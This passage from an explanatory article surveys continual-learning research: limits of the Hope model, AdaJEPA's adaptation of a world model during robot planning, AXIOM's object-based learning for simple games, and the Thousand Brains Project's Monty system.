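The team says that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general". A slow block also has limited capacity, so new material will eventually overwrite what it holds. It is uncertain whether Hope will do as well at larger sizes. The largest Hope model trained from scratch in *Nested Learning* is only about 4% of the size of Gemma 4 31B, and designs that do well at small sizes have often fallen behind at larger ones.

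### A world model that adapts as it plans

Robots get immediate feedback on their predictions, which makes it easier for them to learn in use. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to update a JEPA, a model that predicts representations, during planning. The planner carries out a few movements and compares the predicted result with the real one. One gradient step on the five most recent results then adjusts the last layers of the encoder and the predictor before the planner plans again.

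In one simulated task, the model had to push a block into position. After training on 1,000 recordings with a single block shape, it succeeded 28.1% of the time with fixed parameters and 60.8% when it adapted. A model with fixed parameters trained on 16,000 recordings succeeded 43.5% of the time, so adapting improved success more than sixteen times as much data did. In unfamiliar mazes, the standard version of the method raised success from 53.3% to 66.0%, and adjusting a different layer raised it to 78.7%. In a separate timing test, the updates added at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

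The gains were smaller where the model already did well. In one comparison, success rose from 84.0% to 85.3% over 150 attempts, which could be due to chance. Adapting also helped little when the researchers turned the block red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the block from a fixed marker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small corrections can't fully make up for features missing from the original training. Two of the four researchers, including LeCun, work at AMI Labs, which has a commercial interest in JEPAs.

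*The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from NYU's Center for Data Science, describes AdaJEPA as a world model that "keeps learning after training ends", but it does so only within a single attempt. Each new attempt starts from the original parameters, so the model never accumulates experience, and forgetting is not a problem. A follow-up, *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), tests a version in which the planner's model stays fixed and the adapted copy is used only to translate the planner's chosen actions into commands. On a slippery floor, for example, the copy can find the command that will produce the movement the planner expected.

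### Learning about objects separately

A model is less likely to overwrite old knowledge if it stores new knowledge separately. *AXIOM* (2025) introduces a system that does this for simple video games, without neural networks or gradient descent. AXIOM divides the screen into objects and estimates how they move and interact, updating its estimates after each observation. Suppose a ball has averaged 4 pixels per frame over ten observations, then moves 15 after bouncing off a paddle. AXIOM can add a new category for that kind of movement and leave the old estimate at 4, whereas a simple average would raise it to 5.

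Given only 10,000 steps to learn each game, AXIOM learned more efficiently than the deep reinforcement learning systems in the comparison and used about a tenth as many parameters as standard models. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent trained on 50 million frames per game, but those games were more complex, so the 5,000-fold difference overstates AXIOM's advantage.

Much of AXIOM's efficiency comes from assuming that the world consists of objects. That suits a game of balls and paddles, but it is much less clear how it would help with a contract or a proof. VERSES, the company that developed AXIOM, also sells software based on related ideas.

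*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), from a project of the same name that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, describes a system of many similar learning modules, modelled on the repeated columns of cells in the brain's cortex. Each module learns an object by moving a sensor over it and recording what the sensor detects at each position, as a person might explore a cup with one finger. The modules then vote on what the object is. If one has narrowed it down to a mug or a bowl, and another to a mug or a vase, together they can identify it as a mug.

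The project's first system, Monty, is open source. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) compares it with a vision transformer on recognising objects and reports that Monty learns quickly and continually. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers showed Monty only one side of each object. When it could move around freely, it needed far less computation to do equally well. Monty can learn to recognise a cup without relearning how to recognise a bowl, but the project has not yet shown that its approach works for language or abstract reasoning.
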